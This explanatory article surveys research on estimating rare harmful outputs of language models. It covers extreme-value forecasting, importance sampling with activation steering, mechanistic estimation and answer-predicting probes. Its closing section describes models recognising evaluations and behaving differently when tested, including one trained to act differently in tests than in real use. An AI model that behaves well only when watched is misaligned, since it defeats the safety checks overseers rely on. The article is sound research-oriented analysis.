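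Researchers have also tried predicting a model's abilities from its loss instead of its training compute. The same overview cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability across different model sizes, architectures and ways of splitting text into tokens, as long as the training data stays the same. A developer who changes the data between models can't rely on that relationship.

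*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extrapolate the curves instead of looking for one formula that fits every task. The network's input includes the losses on individual tokens, which a single average would hide. Across 66 tasks, it outperformed a standard type of scaling law by 44% on average. This is a relative gain, so an average error of 10 percentage points would fall to 5.6. Because the network was trained on data from past models, its predictions could be wrong for a new kind of model.

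### Why rare behaviour is expensive to measure

The shop that tested its refund agent on 10,000 old requests could not learn much about failures rarer than a few in 10,000. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to one request in a million. The chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, and getting that chance down to 5% takes

n ≈ ln(20) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3.0 million tests.

This is enough only to see the failure once. The number of failures in a sample varies by about its square root, so measuring the rate to within about 10% takes around 100 failures, which requires about 100 million tests.

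Even very low failure rates matter in widely used systems. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

However, three million tests are necessary only if the tester learns nothing from each one except whether the reply was harmful. A developer can also see the probability the model gives to every possible next token and the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing its output.

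### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the elicitation probability of each query, which is the chance that the model's reply shows some unwanted behaviour. They used these probabilities to study how risk grows with the number of queries.

If the behaviour is one exact reply, its probability can be calculated without sampling. It is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens, and a single run of the model on the finished text gives all of them. A reply of ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, which would take tens of billions of samples to observe. This shortcut is exact, but it covers only one wording, and there are far too many harmful wordings to sum over.

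The forecast is extrapolated from the most dangerous queries in a test set. Suppose that the highest elicitation probability one can expect is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk by one third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues assume that it keeps shrinking by the same proportion for every tenfold increase in queries. It would then be about 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000, which gives forecast probabilities of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60.

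They justify the assumption with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three types of distribution, and one of these, the Gumbel, produces this pattern. They fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

They tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, 10 to 900 times as many. The table compares their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries.

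| Quantity forecast | Typical error, Gumbel method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply (from 1,000 test queries) | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

Individual results varied widely around these averages. In the first row, 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, and the other 28% were off by more than that. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

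Most of these figures are for one exact reply. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues counted any reply that contained a key word, so they had to sample 100 to 500 replies to each query. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. But sampling even 100 replies to each of 1,000 test queries takes 100,000 runs, as many as trying 100,000 new queries once, so much of the saving disappears.

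The forecast also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. An attacker who changes tactics after each refusal would break that assumption. The forecasts are therefore not guaranteed, although the pattern they rely on has some theoretical support.

### Making a rare reply common

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to sample from a version of the model that misbehaves more often and then correct for the change. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful reply one time in ten, and each of these replies is 1,000 times more likely from the altered model than from the original. Each one then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate for the original model is one in 10,000. This estimate would be based on about 50 harmful replies in 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would probably contain none.

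In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made refusals less likely by adding a fixed pattern to the models' activations. They tested five models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 313 harmful requests. Their method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

This is a real shortcut. The estimate is right on average for any altered model that can produce every reply the original can, though a poor choice of alteration makes individual estimates erratic. Like plain sampling, the method depends on the program that judges which replies are harmful.

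The comparison is less informative for the rarest replies. Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 plain samples per request. If harmful replies occur at a rate of one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that those samples contain none.

Their results also show how much a short test can miss. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording can be a poor guide to another.

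Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. Their method writes many replies in parallel and periodically compares the unfinished ones. It copies those that seem to be heading for the rare outcome and drops some of the others. The copies split the original's weight equally to keep the total correct. If an unfinished reply stands for a thousandth of all replies and the method makes ten copies, each copy stands for a ten-thousandth.

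The method uses the model's activations to choose which unfinished replies to copy, which relies on a correlation. If the correlation fails, the method wastes computation, but its estimate remains right on average because the weights don't depend on the correlation holding. Liu and colleagues report that the method was more efficient than plain sampling on several safety tasks, for both small and large models.

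### Estimates for inputs nobody has tried

These methods start from a request someone has already written. A developer might also want to know how often a model would produce a particular output across a huge range of possible inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) in California has worked on this question since before 2024.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model's top choice for the next token is one particular token. They used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with one, two or four layers. They drew random inputs of about 20 to 35 tokens, such as strings of Spanish words or pieces of Python code, and picked tokens whose probability of being the top choice was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true values by running each model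 on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token and then use importance sampling. A third records the model's activations just before the output and splits each record into two parts. It combines the first part from one input with the second part from another, as if the parts were independent. This turns 65,536 inputs into 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial cases without running the model again.

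Assuming independence can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a disaster that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the disaster itself would take about 10¹⁸ samples. But if the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

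All three methods did better than plain sampling with the same number of runs, and the two that search for inputs did best. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that don't search. If a model computed the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash, so a search would return an estimate of zero. But the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random, as with the lamps connected to chains of hashes.

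The ranking of the methods depends partly on how they are scored. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. On the same models, they found that the search methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the method that recombines activations tended to overestimate.

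Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. This favours a method that overestimates, which may suit someone checking for catastrophic failures. Parulekar and Liu proposed a fourth method, which approaches the rare event through a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be the last of six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Their method's estimates were less biased, and it mostly did better when the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. With the original score, the method that overestimates could still score better.

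All of these measurements are of single tokens from very small models. Wu and Hilton call their setting unrealistic because a developer could filter out a dangerous token, and because the worrying behaviours involve long texts or plans.

### Averages from the weights alone

For some networks, one can estimate the average output without running them at all. Take a single artificial neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. It computes z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and outputs z if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, z also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average output is then

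5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.995.

Plain sampling would need about 85,000 runs to get the average to within about 0.01.

The calculation gets harder after the first layer because the neurons' outputs no longer follow a bell curve, and they depend on one another because they share inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from bell curves and tracks corrections to them from layer to layer. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain neural network in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. "Random" means that its weights still have their random values from before training.

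They tested the method on networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, it matched the accuracy of sampling with about a thousandth of the arithmetic. With four, the saving was a factor of 10 to 100, and with eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. For networks with a fixed number of layers, they also proved that the saving grows in proportion to the width, provided that the estimate has to be precise enough. (The proof covers a slightly different type of neuron from the one in most of the experiments.)

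The method's advantage over sampling was greater for rare outputs. Using as much arithmetic as 5,695 ordinary runs, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%. Sampling with that many runs would almost always give an estimate of zero.

This is the most clearly proven shortcut among these results, but it applies to untrained networks, which can't do anything yet. A network with four hidden layers of this width has about 330,000 weights, compared with billions in a language model. Training also creates dependencies between neurons that the method doesn't track. The Alignment Research Center says in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that the method will have to handle trained networks before it has any practical use. It also says that the method often takes longer than sampling on real hardware, even when it does less arithmetic, because the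 code isn't optimised.

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation of its structure, roughly no longer than the network itself, that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average outputs at least as well as sampling does. A broader version of the idea, which Wu and colleagues call "bold", would imply, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

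An explanation may exist but be too hard to find, so the Alignment Research Center has a second version of the conjecture, in which finding the explanation takes at most a constant factor more computing than training the network. Neither version has a proof. Both concern averages over many inputs, so even if they were true, they would not show that anyone could get a single output without running the network.

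### Reading an answer before the reasoning ends

A model that writes out long reasoning before it answers is the obvious place to look for a shortcut to predicting a single output. If the model's activations already reveal the answer at the start, an observer could skip the rest of the run. To check this, researchers train a probe, a small program that learns to predict the final answer from the activations.

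*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a simple probe for yes/no questions. It averages the model's activations at the last token before the reasoning starts, separately for the questions the model eventually answers "yes" and those it answers "no". The difference between the two averages is a direction, and the probe scores each new question by how closely its activations align with that direction. The experiment randomly varies whether option A or option B means "yes", so that the probe doesn't just learn a preference for one of the options.

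More complicated answers need a better probe. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested probes on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. Linear probes, which read the activations at one token, did little better than chance at every layer and position. Probes that could weigh all the tokens up to that point succeeded when they used activations from the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers or the last three quarters of GPT-OSS's. Someone who had tried only linear probes could have concluded that the answer wasn't in the activations until the reasoning produced it.

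The researchers trained these probes on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and tested them on 528 other MMLU questions and 157 difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond. Extra training on 20 questions hardly improved their accuracy, so the probes did not need much adjustment for a new test. With only 157 questions, chance alone can change measured accuracy by up to 8 percentage points in either direction.

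A probe's success can be misleading, because many answers are predictable from the question alone. Random guessing, which is right 25% of the time with four options, is therefore a weak baseline. Suppose a reasoning model answers 90% of the questions correctly and a small model answers 70% correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will choose the same option about 64% of the time. A probe that predicts the reasoning model's answers with 64% accuracy would then do no better than the small model, which has no access to the reasoning model's activations.

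Predictability also depends on the type of question. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier experiment that used a linear probe on a model's activations, taken straight after the question, to predict whether its answer would be correct. The probe did better than chance on trivia but less well on mathematics. This would make sense if a model can recall a fact at once but has to work out a sum, although a better probe might find more information in the activations.

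When a probe works, it can save nearly all the computation of a long answer, apart from the full runs used to train it. But unlike importance sampling, it has no guarantee, because it relies on a correlation between activations and answers in past runs. That correlation may not hold if the questions change or the developer retrains the model.

### When the model recognises a test

More computing doesn't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and never misbehaves when it does, but misbehaves in one real task in 1,000. Only about 500 of 10,000 tests could reveal the problem, and there is a 61% chance that none of them would. In 10,000 real tasks, the model would fail about ten times.

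Models can often tell evaluations from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites a benchmark in which nine leading models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from an evaluation. The best score was 0.83, meaning that the model would rate a transcript from a test as more test-like than one from real use 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. For transcripts of agents carrying out tasks, the best score was 0.95. *EvalDetectBench* found that the wording of the question noticeably affects such scores.

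They also show only that models can recognise tests when asked, and the evidence on whether this changes their behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. It also describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints (notes on the kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluations but not in real use. The model added fewer type hints when they shifted its activations towards those of real use.

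*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge the alignment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. Counting such remarks can underestimate how often a model recognises a test, since it may do so without mentioning it.

None of the sampling methods solves this, because an estimate that is exactly right for test requests may still be wrong for real ones. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophic action over a range of inputs wide enough to give every possible real situation at least a tiny chance of appearing. If the model would misbehave in any of those situations, the probability would be above zero, even if the model had passed every test. But it might be far too small to measure by sampling, and their own methods have worked only for single tokens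 from models with up to four layers.
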